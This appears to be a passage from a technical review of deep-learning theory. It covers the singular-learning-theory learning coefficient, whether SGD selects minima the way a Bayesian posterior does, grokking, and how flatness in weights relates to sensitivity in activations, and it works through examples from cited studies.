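Lau and colleagues also compared SGD with Entropy-SGD, which is designed to minimise the free energy around the current weights, an objective close to lowering λ̂. In networks with 1.86 million parameters, trained on handwritten digits, Entropy-SGD ended at a lower λ̂ than SGD over 80 runs of each, with both values around 1,000. In the experiments by Zhang, Reid and colleagues described earlier, switching to Entropy-SGD hardly changed test accuracy. The networks and tasks were different, so this doesn't show that lowering λ̂ is useless. Comparing the two optimisers on both λ̂ and test accuracy in the same runs would be a better test than another correlation.

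Singular learning theory predicts the size of the error as well as the ranking. With λ = 1,000 and 60,000 training images, the formula λ/n gives an expected error of 0.017 nats per image for a Bayesian learner. Comparing that number with the test loss of the same networks would be a stricter test of the theory than checking the ranking, but a mismatch could also mean that λ̂ is a poor estimate of λ or that SGD does not behave like a Bayesian learner.

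### Why λ̂ can rise while a network improves

Within a single training run, λ̂ often rises as the training loss falls, the opposite of what comparisons between finished networks might suggest. Lau and colleagues describe work by Zhongtian Chen and others on a small model, in which the training loss falls in steps as the learning coefficient rises in steps. They also cite Jesse Hoogland and colleagues (2024), who used λ̂ to detect transitions in transformer language models as they developed in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the text they are given.

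A rising λ̂ is compatible with the theory because the free energy, roughly nL + λ log n, still falls if the better fit outweighs the extra complexity. Suppose a language model trained on 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) lowers its loss by 0.1 nats per token while its learning coefficient rises by 20. The better fit lowers the free energy by 500 million nats, and the extra complexity raises it by about 450. The expected loss on new text also falls, because the λ/n term grows by only 4 billionths of a nat per token. A model that has learned more about language will usually need more precisely specified weights, but with this much data the added complexity has a negligible effect on free energy and expected loss.

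In the ResNet18 experiment, by contrast, the finished networks had nearly the same training loss, so the first term of the free energy was about equal for all of them, and the theory favours the one with the lowest λ. A lower λ̂ is therefore a reason to prefer one of two networks that fit equally well. This reasoning doesn't extend to an early checkpoint, which has a low λ̂ because it has learned very little.

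Observing a rise in λ̂ also hardly tests the theory. With billions of tokens, this trade-off allows almost any increase in λ that comes with a visible improvement in loss, and it allows a decrease too. The runs support the narrower claim that sudden changes in λ̂ can reveal when a network's internal structure is changing. This helps researchers find out what a network learns and when, even if λ̂ does not predict its test error.

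### λ̂ and sharpness on the same networks

None of these studies ranks the same networks by both λ̂ and a standard sharpness measure to see which better predicts test error. The closest comparison is between two studies of weight decay in ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10. Lau and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowered λ̂, while Mason-Williams and colleagues found that it raised both κ and the Fisher–Rao norm. This could mean that λ̂ and sharpness measure different things. But the two studies also used different weight decay strengths, learning rates and training lengths, any of which could explain the contrast.

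A fair comparison would stop every network at the same training loss, as Jiang and colleagues did, and run the sampler long enough for shallow directions to count towards λ̂. It would also vary settings such as dropout and depth, where sharpness has failed to predict generalisation before. If λ̂ predicted the generalisation gap across those settings, and still did so among networks with equal Hessian traces, that would be evidence that it provides information about generalisation that curvature does not.

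## Whether gradient descent selects minima as a Bayesian posterior does

A low learning coefficient, λ, is a reason to expect a Bayesian posterior to favour a region of parameter space, but we can infer little from it about a trained network unless SGD favours the same regions. Singular learning theory describes how the posterior changes as the number of examples, n, grows, whereas a network usually trains on a fixed dataset for a length of time that the theory does not include.

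A region's posterior probability also depends on its loss and volume, not on how hard it is to reach from the starting weights. SGD moves in small steps, so a ridge of high loss can keep it from reaching a region. A process that samples the posterior by random motion crosses a ridge at a rate roughly proportional to e^(−nh), where n is the number of training examples and h is the ridge's height in average loss. With 1,000 examples and a height of 0.05, this factor is e^−50, or about 2 × 10^−22. Even a correct sampler may therefore never visit the region with most of the probability.

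### When SGD noise acts like sampling

The SGLD sampler used to compute λ̂ is a version of Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient descent so that, over a long run, it visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability. SGD's batch noise could have the same effect.

SGD selects minima exactly as a Bayesian posterior does only under strong conditions. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would follow Langevin dynamics if its noise were the same everywhere in parameter space and equally strong in every direction. The temperature would then depend on the amount of noise, and SGD would sample the posterior if the temperature were 1. Its probability of being at a given minimum would be proportional to the evidence for that minimum, e^(−F), where F is the local free energy.

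*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size. SGD first moves towards an optimum and then bounces around it, and with suitable settings the distribution of the points it visits there approximates a posterior. However, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, point out that this kind of analysis requires quadratic minima. That excludes the degenerate minima that singular learning theory is about.

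SGD's noise meets neither condition in the two-weight model f(x) = abx. Suppose the labels are y = x plus random noise, and each batch has one example. The gradient of the squared error is then 2(abx − y)x times the vector (b, a), so every step from a point in the valley ab = 1 is perpendicular to the valley. Langevin noise would also push the weights along the valley, but SGD's noise has no component in that direction. SGD's noise is also stronger where a² + b² is larger.

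With a learning rate of η, one step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − g², where g = 2η(abx − y)x. Label noise keeps g from settling at zero, so a² − b² keeps shrinking and SGD drifts towards the flattest points, (1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the label noise has variance 1 and η is 0.01, a² − b² halves about every 1,700 steps. A posterior with a broad prior does not concentrate around these points in the same way, because each tenfold increase in a along the valley adds the same low-loss area. SGD therefore favours flatness more strongly than the posterior does in this model.

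Without label noise, every example is fitted perfectly along the whole valley, so all the gradients there are zero. SGD therefore stops where it reaches the valley instead of sampling it.

### Diffusion through degenerate regions

Hennick and De Baerdemacker try to extend the sampling argument to degenerate minima. They model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which the low-loss regions are the pores. An ordinary diffusing particle travels a distance proportional to √t in time t. In their model, the weights travel a distance

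R(t) ∝ t^(d_s/(2λ))

Here λ is the LLC and d_s, the spectral dimension, describes how quickly the process spreads through the volume open to it. In a region where λ is roughly constant, SGD settles into a distribution proportional to

e^(−γL/D), with D = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s)

where L is the training loss, γ is the learning rate, and ξ is the length scale of the measurement. This has the form of a posterior with a uniform prior, but with a temperature that depends on how freely SGD moves in the region. The theory covers the distribution within such a region, which is a weaker result than predicting the odds between distant basins.

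The measured movements fit power laws well. For a language model with one million parameters, the exponent was 0.33, so the weights moved about 2.1 times as far in ten times as many steps, compared with 3.2 times as far for ordinary diffusion. For an 18-layer residual network, the exponent was 0.004, so the weights had almost stopped moving.

These fits don't test the role of λ, because Hennick and De Baerdemacker calculate d_s from the slope of the same curve. Their theory also predicts that d_s never exceeds λ, but with d_s calculated this way, that only means the exponent never exceeds ½, which would be true of any slowly moving weights, whatever their λ.

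In a second, more direct comparison of SGD with a sampler, Hennick and De Baerdemacker trained many identical networks to separate two crescents of points, grouped the solutions into clusters, and compared each cluster's share with its share under SGLD. SGD ended up in one cluster more often than SGLD did. After they corrected for the different temperatures, the two distributions nearly matched, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. But they chose ξ by comparing how well the theory fit the SGD results at different values. The experiment shows that the correction can work on a small problem, but a stricter test would fix ξ in advance.

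The theory also assumes large batches, a small learning rate and an approximate steady state. It therefore leaves out the instability at large step sizes, which may be one of the main reasons SGD finds flat regions.

### How often SGD and Bayesian sampling find the same functions

Drifting along a valley changes the weights but not the network's predictions, so SGD could sample weights poorly and still sample functions well. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested this on the task of classifying handwritten digits as odd or even. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on 10,000 images, and repeated the training a million times from different random weights. Each run stopped as soon as the network classified every training image correctly.

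They then recorded each network's answers on 100 test images and counted each distinct list of answers as one function. There are 2^100 possible lists, or about 1.3 × 10^30. For the Bayesian comparison, they drew a million samples from a Gaussian process fitted to the same training images.

The SGD runs and the Bayesian samples had 913 functions in common. These made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Bayesian samples, and a few tens of functions made up 90% of each. The probabilities that the two methods gave a function were usually within a factor of ten of each other. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues found similar agreement with other optimisers, and on pictures of clothing, film reviews and a small ionosphere dataset.

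This is strong evidence that, at least in networks like these, the preference for functions that generalise is already present in P(f) before any training and doesn't come mainly from SGD. Only about one in 10^25 of the possible functions makes three or fewer errors on the test images, yet both methods concentrated on that fraction.

The match between individual probabilities is less impressive than it looks. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole function is roughly a product of 100 probabilities, one per image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few digits will therefore assign similar probabilities to hundreds of functions. This agreement isn't automatic, though. When the same team tested the neural tangent kernel, which describes infinitely wide networks trained with infinitely small steps,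 the functions found with it made up only 65.8% of the SGD runs.

A Gaussian process is also a favourable comparison for wide networks, whose hidden units change little during training. Mingard's later thesis says that optimisers approximate Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation fails when networks learn new features. Deep networks are used in large part to learn features, so the result may not extend to the networks people most want to explain.

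In *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2023), Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues replaced gradient descent with random guessing, keeping only weights that fit the training data. According to Fan, Sandlund and Ko in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025), these networks generalised about as well as those found by gradient descent on small versions of the handwritten-digit task. This method samples exactly from the posterior over perfect fits, so the test needs no Gaussian-process approximation.

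Guessing weights quickly becomes infeasible as the number of training images grows. If random weights gave every labelling of two classes with equal probability, fitting 20 images would take about a million guesses, and fitting 100 would take about 10^30. Random weights produce simple functions more often, which reduces the number of guesses, but not enough to train a large network this way. The experiment shows that gradients aren't necessary for generalisation on small tasks, but it doesn't establish what they add on large ones.

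### Basin volume and the size of the dataset

If SGD behaved like a posterior sampler, it should usually find basins that are large compared with others that fit the same data. Fan and colleagues tested this by training networks on datasets of different sizes and comparing the sizes of their basins on the same training set. They started from each network's weights, moved in 500 random directions until the training loss reached a threshold, usually 0.1, and estimated the basin's volume from the distances.

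A network trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is a low-loss solution for the small dataset too. Training on just those 60 images finds a different solution, which had a larger basin in the small dataset's loss landscape but a test accuracy of about 67.5%, compared with 97.7% for the network trained on all 60,000.

Fan and colleagues attribute this to how extra data change the landscape. Almost all basins shrink as the dataset grows, but those that fit the new examples badly shrink fastest and can disappear. The small basin that generalises well then becomes the largest one left. On several image tasks, the largest distance they could move from the minimum followed a power law in the number of examples, with an exponent of −0.18 for a simple network on handwritten digits and −0.34 for one on CIFAR10. A thousandfold increase in data therefore shortens the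 distance by a factor of about 3.6 for the digits network and 10 for the CIFAR10 network. For a network with 100,000 parameters, shrinking every direction by a factor of 3.6 reduces the volume by a factor of about 10^55,000.

These results are compatible with a posterior, which also favours large basins until the data provide evidence against them. They do refute the idea that the flatter of two networks generalises better even if the two were trained on different amounts of data. However, training on extra images with wrong labels also made the basins smaller, so small basins are not good in themselves. On a fixed dataset, SAM found larger basins and modestly improved test accuracy.

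Results were less clear on two tasks, modular arithmetic and a spiral-shaped classification problem. With enough data, training on these tasks sometimes found basins smaller than those from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that there may be many such basins, with a large total volume. A posterior would also count their total volume, but the explanation is hard to test without knowing how many basins there are.

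A more basic weakness is that the volume estimates are probably better evidence about average curvature than about volume. In a bowl with many dimensions, nearly all random directions have about the same curvature, so the distances measured along them mainly reflect the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The true volume depends on the product of the eigenvalues, and most of it lies along rare directions that 500 samples will almost certainly miss.

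### Pentagons and hexagons

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) compares SGD with the Bayesian posterior in a network small enough for the posterior to be sampled properly. The network is trained to compress six inputs into two numbers and reconstruct the inputs from those numbers. Only one input is active in each example. The network has 18 parameters, two weights and a bias for each input.

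The two weights for an input give a point in the plane, and in good solutions these points lie at the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents only five of the six inputs, with a loss of 0.0687 and a λ of 7. A hexagon represents all six, with a loss of 0.0482 and a λ of 8.5. In the pentagon, the sixth input's two weights and bias are free to vary. In the hexagon all three are fixed, and each adds ½ to λ.

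The free-energy formula predicts that the posterior should switch from pentagons to hexagons at about 600 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten datasets of each size and found the switch between 600 and 700. This is a good test of competition between basins because they calculated both values of λ exactly instead of estimating them. The result also shows that the formula can work with only a few hundred examples, although they warn against reading much into the agreement below 400.

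Chen and colleagues then trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples. In 400 of the runs, training started from posterior samples for a dataset of 100 examples. The loss fell in steps while λ̂ rose, and between steps the network stayed near configurations they had identified earlier. The same configurations therefore influence both SGD and the posterior, and SGD tends to move from simpler ones to more complex ones.

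SGD did not follow the posterior's order, though. Chen and colleagues never saw it move from a pentagon to a hexagon, although the hexagon has the higher posterior probability at 1,000 examples. Some runs kept the pentagon and raised the sixth bias to 1/12, the average value of the missing input. This lowers the loss to 0.0618 and raises λ to 8.5. The hexagon has the same λ and a lower loss, so the main terms of its free energy are lower than this solution's at every dataset size. SGD probably reached the worse solution because that required adjusting only one bias, whereas forming a hexagon requires rearranging all the points.

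Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever SGD moves from one configuration to another, the posterior also shifts from favouring the first to favouring the second at some dataset size. The posterior may also make shifts that SGD never makes. Their analysis supported the hypothesis for most of the moves they saw, but was inconclusive for two. The hypothesis could fail if SGD moved to a configuration with both a lower loss and a lower λ, because the posterior would then give more weight to the new configuration at every dataset size, so no shift would occur.

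### Which basin is better and when SGD reaches it

Grokking may be a case of this kind. The network goes from memorising to generalising while the dataset stays the same, so the posterior doesn't change. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, therefore separate which basin has the higher posterior probability from when SGD reaches it. They suggest that the generalising basin has a lower λ and the higher posterior probability throughout, while the optimiser determines how long the network takes to get there.

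Their networks add two numbers modulo a prime p. There are K hidden units, which square their inputs, and p outputs. Cullen and colleagues derived exact formulas for λ under certain assumptions:

- For a memorising network whose hidden layer stays at its random starting weights, λ lies between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2.
- For a generalising network that has trained both layers and uses all its hidden units, λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

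In the paper's main experiment, p was 53 and K was 1,024. The formulas then give a λ between 2,782.5 and 27,136 for memorising and 80,896 for generalising, but the paper's explanation requires λ to be lower for generalising.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the memorising formula treats the hidden weights as fixed, and letting them vary could raise λ. The generalising formula assumes almost no redundancy. A regular model with the same 162,816 parameters would have a λ of 81,408, and the formula subtracts only ½ for each hidden unit, to account for rescaling. Cullen and colleagues note that a solution with fewer effective units would have a lower λ. Such a solution would have to use fewer than 344 of the 1,024 units to fall below the upper limit for memorising, and no more than 35 to fall below the lower limit. They also found that the final λ̂ grew in proportion to K, which suggests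 that wider networks don't just contain the same small solution plus idle units.

The case for a drop in λ therefore depends on the estimates. Across 100 runs, λ̂ rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved, while training accuracy barely changed. The networks used squared error, so the fall wasn't caused by the growing confidence that complicates comparisons between classifiers. The trace of the Hessian closely followed λ̂ until the networks had generalised, then rose while λ̂ kept falling. λ̂ therefore measured something different from average curvature, although the two gave much the same information during the transition.

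Fan and colleagues got a different result on modular arithmetic. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose, but basin volume fell steadily. The volume at one loss threshold can be smaller even when λ is lower. That doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Fan and colleagues' method mainly reflects average curvature, which fell during the transition in Cullen and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so it would be useful to measure both quantities in the same runs.

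### Changing which solution SGD learns

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) changed the training data to try to control which solution SGD finds. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, such as (())(). The training set left out strings like ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network could therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a network that checks the nesting rejects them.

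With the original data, most networks learned to count, but some learned to check the nesting. The average accuracy on the omitted strings was 0.310. This mixture is a problem for the idea that SGD samples the posterior. If two solutions fit 10,000 examples equally well, each difference of 1 in λ changes the posterior odds by a factor of about 10,000. For both rules to be common, their λ values would have to be almost equal, or smaller terms in the free energy would have to cancel the difference. It seems more likely that the random starting weights often decide which rule a network learns.

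Wang and Murfet then measured how giving more weight to each training string would change λ for the two solutions. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised λ for the nesting solution. Adding more of these strings raised λ̂ substantially in networks that checked the nesting but had little effect on it in networks that counted. All 100 networks trained on the new data learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings fell to 0.004.

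They also tried to favour nesting by adding strings that should have raised λ for counting. Instead, λ̂ fell for both solutions, though more for nesting, and average accuracy on the omitted strings rose to 0.497. The intervention worked for a different reason than they intended, but SGD still moved towards the solution whose λ̂ had fallen more.

This is better evidence than a correlation, because Wang and Murfet changed the data and got the shifts they aimed for. Both rules give the same answer on every added string, so the labels alone don't favour either one. But the new strings also change the gradients from the start of training, and may make one rule easier to learn. A stronger test would add strings that change the gradients by a similar amount but leave the gap in λ̂ unchanged. Wang and Murfet describe the match between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

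### How much of the posterior's preference carries over

SGD seems to favour the same functions as the posterior when the differences in parameter-space volume are enormous, even if it doesn't sample the posterior accurately. If one function occupies 10^20 times as much parameter space as another, SGD's odds can differ from the posterior's by a factor of a million and it will still nearly always find the first. That may be enough to explain why wide networks avoid most of the functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples.

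Smaller differences in λ are a less reliable guide to which basin SGD reaches, because a ridge in the loss between a basin and the starting weights can easily matter more than a slightly lower λ. The posterior also doesn't predict how long SGD will take to reach a basin, or where it will stop along a valley of equivalent weights.

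## How flatness in weights is connected to flatness in activations

So far, flatness has meant that the loss changes little when a network's weights change. A network that is flat in this sense can still react strongly to a small change in its activations. But the two kinds of sensitivity are related because every layer multiplies activations by weights, so changing one can have the same effect as changing the other.

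### The link in one layer

Suppose a layer takes in activations h and computes z = Wh, and the rest of the network turns z into a single output f. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to z. By the chain rule,

- the gradient with respect to W is ghᵀ
- the gradient with respect to h is Wᵀg.

The gradient for W is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢhⱼ, so its length is ‖g‖ × ‖h‖. The gradient for h has a length of at most ‖W‖ × ‖g‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Eliminating ‖g‖ gives

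sensitivity to h ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖h‖) × sensitivity to W

If ‖W‖ is 5, the sensitivity to W is 0.2 and ‖h‖ is 10, a small change in the activations changes the output by at most 0.1 times the size of that change.

The same link holds for larger changes. Moving h by Δ changes z by WΔ, and so does adding the matrix WΔhᵀ/‖h‖² to W. That matrix has size at most ‖W‖‖Δ‖/‖h‖, so with the same numbers, any activation change of size 1 has the same effect on z as some weight change of size at most 0.5. If the output for this input stays constant under every weight change of size up to 0.5, it therefore also stays constant under every activation change of size up to 1.

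The converse can fail. If W maps every h into the same plane, changing W can move z out of that plane, but changing h cannot.

### From the Hessian to the inputs

Ma and Ying (2021) used this inequality in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* to connect flat minima to smooth functions. They applied it to the first layer, where h is the input x, and took the loss to be the average of ½(f − y)² over the training examples.

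For one example and one weight θ, the second derivative of this loss is

(∂f/∂θ)² + (f − y) ∂²f/∂θ²

If the network fits every example exactly, f − y is zero and only the square remains. The trace of the Hessian is then the average over examples of the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to all the weights. Squares cannot cancel, so a small trace means small gradients on average. Combining this with the inequality for the first layer's weights W₁ gives

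average squared sensitivity to x ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖x‖²) × trace

If ‖W₁‖ = 2, every input has length at least 10 and the trace is 4, then the right-hand side is 0.16, so the typical sensitivity is at most 0.4.

Ma and Ying checked the relation in a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and in VGG-11, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR10. Sensitivity to the weights was strongly correlated with sensitivity to the inputs across solutions from different training runs. Large learning rates and small batches tended to reduce both.

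The argument depends on squared error. Under cross-entropy loss, an increase in confidence is enough to lower the curvature, so a minimum can look very flat while the score still responds strongly to changes in the activations. The probability responds much less because it has saturated. Whether a confident network counts as flat in its activations therefore depends on whether one measures the score or the probability.

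### Flat minima and compressed representations

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, extended the argument to networks with several outputs and to every layer. (This is not the Chen who studied pentagons and hexagons.) By compression they mean that a small cloud of points around an input shrinks as it passes through the network. They measured it with the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, in two ways:

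- The volume ratio is the factor by which the volume of the cloud changes. It equals the product of the Jacobian's singular values, the factors by which the Jacobian stretches different perpendicular directions.
- The maximum sensitivity is the largest singular value, so it gives the greatest possible change in the output per unit change in the input.

The measures of volume change and sensitivity are both averages over the training examples. They can differ a lot. For example, a network that scales one direction by 2 and another by 0.01 shrinks volume to a fiftieth but is still quite sensitive to changes in the first direction.

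The Hessian trace gives an upper bound on both volume and maximum sensitivity, but the bound on volume is very loose because it has to allow for almost all the sharpness coming from one example. With ten outputs and 100 examples of equal length, the bound is a billion times higher than necessary if every example has gradients of the same size. Chen and colleagues found that maximum sensitivity was more closely correlated with sharpness than volume was.

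Their network-wide measure adds up the maximum sensitivity of the output to the activations entering each layer. It satisfies

network-wide sensitivity ≤ √(average over examples of Σ ‖W_l‖²/‖h_l‖²) × √trace

where the sum runs over the layers l. This limit uses the gradients of all the layers, whereas Ma and Ying's replaces the first layer's gradient with the gradient for every weight in the network. In a four-layer fully connected network, that replacement caused most of the slack.

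Chen and colleagues tracked VGG-11 during training with three learning rates and three batch sizes, averaging over five random starts. Once the networks fitted the data closely, sharpness and both kinds of sensitivity fell together. Higher learning rates and smaller batches gave flatter minima and stronger compression. But with batches of 32, sharpness stopped falling after about 50,000 steps while volume kept shrinking, so something besides flatness was compressing the representations.

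They then trained 100 networks for each of three combinations of architecture and dataset. Sharpness was positively correlated with maximum sensitivity in all three. But in the fully connected networks, sensitivity to the input was negatively correlated with the first-layer limit on it, because of the factor involving the first layer's weights. The network-wide version of this correlation was positive in all three combinations.

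Comparing different architectures requires more normalisation. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between raw sharpness and raw sensitivity across 181 pretrained vision transformers. A positive trend appeared when they multiplied sensitivity by the length of the input and measured sharpness with noise proportional to each weight. Two groups of models, MobileViT and FastViT, were outliers.

The inequality is a better reason to connect flatness and compression than these correlations, because a training setting could affect each separately. But the inequality only sets an upper limit on sensitivity, so a sharp network can also have low sensitivity. For example, as VGG-11 trained, its sharpness on test images rose, yet the volume around those images still fell. Misclassified images had even higher sharpness and weaker compression, although the formula that equates sharpness with squared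 gradients is least reliable for them because f − y isn't close to zero.

A limit on the output also doesn't always carry over to hidden activations. If a classifier has 512 features in its last hidden layer and ten classes, at least 502 directions in feature space have no effect on the scores. Changes to the input can move the features along those directions without affecting the loss, so a flat loss doesn't limit this movement. Chen and colleagues' bound on the last hidden layer is useful only when there are at least as many classes as features. This is common in language models, where each possible next token is a class.

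Compression also differs from generalisation. In these experiments, sharpness correlated more strongly with compression than with the generalisation gap. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model searching a long document for one fact should ignore a typo but react to a change in the question. If its response were flat in every direction, it would not react to that change.

### Moving the features by changing the weights

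Relative flatness, the measure κ that multiplies the Hessian by the size of a layer's weights, uses a related identity. For any square matrix A,

W(I + A)h = W(h + Ah)

Changing the weights from W to W(I + A) therefore has the same effect as moving each example's features from h to h + Ah. The weight change WA grows in proportion to W, which is why κ includes the weights as well as the Hessian.

*Relative Flatness and Generalization* proves what this means for the loss at a minimum. Suppose the layer has m features, and each feature vector moves by δ times its own length, with A a random rotation or reflection multiplied by δ. The average increase in training loss is then

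δ²κ / (2m)

plus terms of order δ³. With 512 features, κ = 100 and δ = 0.1, the increase is about 0.001.

*FAM* (2023), which uses relative flatness as a penalty during training, explains how this relates to performance on new data. The theory splits the generalisation gap into two parts: how well the training set represents its distribution, and how robust the loss is to small changes in the features. If the training set is representative, the gap depends mainly on the second part. The theorem also assumes that a small change in the features doesn't change the correct label, which may fail for a handwritten 4 that looks almost like a 9.

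The result is an average over random directions, so it can hide one very sensitive direction. If the loss for an example rises along only one of 512 feature directions, a random move raises it on average by 1/512 as much as a move of the same length in that direction, which is the one an attacker would choose.

An attacker could also choose a different move for each example, whereas relative flatness applies the same A to all of them. With a single A, the first-order changes in loss cancel across the training set because the average slope at a minimum is zero, but with separate moves they need not cancel. Walter and colleagues overlook this in the robustness guarantee discussed earlier.

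Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between relative flatness in the last layer and their compression measures. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem concerns average changes to the features in one layer, while their main measure is how the output responds to the worst change in the input.

### Where the link weakens

Large weights can make the limit useless because it contains the factor ‖W‖/‖h‖. Suppose the two-weight model f(x) = abx has target y = x, every input is 1 or −1, and the loss is ½(f − y)². The trace is then a² + b², so Ma and Ying's limit on the sensitivity to x is |a|√(a² + b²).

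| Weights (a, b) | Hessian trace | Limit on sensitivity | Actual sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 100 | 1 |
| (0.1, 10) | 100.01 | 1.00 | 1 |

All three networks compute the same function, and one of the sharpest has the tightest limit. Sensitivity to the hidden activation ax also depends on the weights. It equals |b|, which is 1, 0.1 and 10 in the three networks. Multiplying this sensitivity by the size of the activation gives 1 in each case, so comparisons between networks should use relative changes in activations.

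Ma and Ying acknowledge the problem with large weights but argue that SGD avoids such lopsided solutions, because training with small steps keeps neighbouring layers balanced. In their fully connected network, the norm of the first layer's weights rose from 1.03 to 2.26 over the first 20,000 steps, then only to 2.27 by step 50,000.

The trace of the Hessian limits the network's sensitivity only at the training inputs, so the network can still be very sensitive to inputs far from them. Suppose the training inputs all lie between 0 and 1 and the network includes the term 1,000 × ReLU(x − 2). This term is zero at every training input and stays zero when the weights change slightly, so it adds nothing to the Hessian. Above x = 2, however, it adds 1,000 to the slope of the output.

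Ma and Ying extend the limit to a neighbourhood of each training input, provided the gradients don't grow too fast when the weights change. For example, if ‖W₁‖ = 5 and ‖x‖ = 10, controlling the gradients for weight changes of up to 0.1 extends the limit to inputs within 0.2 of x. Their guarantee of generalisation also requires most test inputs to lie within a small distance r of a training input. The resulting limit on the error includes a term proportional to n^(1/k) r², where n is the number of examples and k is the order of the gradient moments that stable training controls.

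Flatness alone corresponds to k = 1, so r has to shrink faster than 1/√n. On an m-dimensional surface, the distance to the nearest training example shrinks roughly as n^(−1/m), which is fast enough only if m is 1. Photographs vary along many more dimensions, so the guarantee needs higher moments and a stricter kind of stability.

The matching theorem on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to small input changes chosen to cause errors, is also weak at k = 1. Its bound contains the factor 2√(nd/η), where d is the number of weights and η the learning rate. For n = 50,000 examples, 1.2 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, this factor is about 1.5 million. The theorem relates flatness to robustness, but gives no useful guarantee for a network of that size.

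Many networks have **skip connections**, which add a layer's input to its output, so that z = h + φ(Wh), where φ is non-linear. A change in h then reaches the rest of the network directly as well as through W. If φ is a ReLU and all its units are off, the gradient with respect to W is zero, but the direct path still passes on the full change in h.

Chen and colleagues handle this by bounding how much each layer adds to the sensitivity. The sensitivity at the input is then at most the norm of the final layer's weights plus the sum of these bounds. If the final norm is 5 and each of 30 layers adds at most 0.1, the bound is 5 + 3 = 8. Making the earlier layers' weights flatter reduces the 3 but not the 5.

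A language model applies the same W to the activations of every token, so the gradient for W is a sum with one term per token, g₁h₁ᵀ + g₂h₂ᵀ + …. The terms can cancel even when each is large. This matters for the inequality, but neither Ma and Ying nor Chen and colleagues discuss it.

Suppose two tokens each have an activation of 10. The layer multiplies both by the weight w = 0.1, and the output is the first result times b₁ = 1 plus the second times b₂ = −1. The output is zero whatever w is, so the gradient for w is zero. The gradients for b₁ and b₂ are 1 each, and Ma and Ying's formula gives an upper bound of 0.01 on the output's sensitivity to the two activations. The true sensitivity is 0.14, so the inequality fails.

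Convolutional networks reuse weights across positions in an image, so the same failure can occur in them. The evidence for the link in VGG-11 therefore comes more from the experiments than from the proof. Exact cancellation on every training example is probably rare, but partial cancellation could make the loss look flatter in the weights than in the activations.

The identity for relative flatness still holds with shared weights, but replacing W with W(I + A) now corresponds to adding Ax to every token's activation vector x at once. A network can be insensitive to this joint change and still be highly sensitive to a change in only one token's activations.

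### When activations make the weights degenerate

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) also traced flat directions in weight space to structure in a network's activations. They used a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of an altered network and those of the original. The trained weights always minimise this loss, even if training stopped early, and a weight change keeps the loss at its minimum only if it preserves the output on every training example.

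Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and its input activations h span only 60 dimensions across the training set. That leaves 40 perpendicular directions u in which no training activation has a component, so uᵀh = 0. Adding vuᵀ to the weight matrix W, for any vector v, leaves Wh unchanged on the training set, because the added term v(uᵀh) is zero. Each v has 100 entries, so the layer's 10,000-dimensional weight space has 40 × 100 = 4,000 free directions.

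In the simplest case, the loss curves in every direction in weight space that isn't free, and the learning coefficient λ is half the number of curved directions. The unused activation dimensions therefore lower λ by 2,000. This λ describes the behavioural loss on the training set. The same reduction would apply to the population loss only if the activations also stayed within the 60 dimensions on new data.

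Real activations almost never have exactly zero variance in any direction. At a loss tolerance of ε, Bushnaq and colleagues treat a direction as unused if the typical size of the activations along it is below about √ε. For ε = 10⁻⁴ this threshold is 0.01, and changing a weight on a direction at the threshold by 1 would change the layer's output by only about 0.01. The number of directions counted as unused therefore depends on the tolerance, as does the estimated learning coefficient.

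Despite this degeneracy, the network can still be sensitive to changes in its activations. The values of W along an unused direction have no effect on the training loss, so they can be arbitrarily large. If W stretches that direction by 1,000, moving h along it by 0.01 changes z by 10. The activations never move along this direction during training, but an unusual input or an experimenter's edit can move them along it.

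Weight decay can turn unused directions into flat ones. It shrinks weights that don't affect the training loss, so the layer gradually stops responding to those directions. With plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, such a weight halves about every 14,000 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this is one way weight decay improves generalisation, because the network then doesn't respond to kinds of variation that were absent from the training data.

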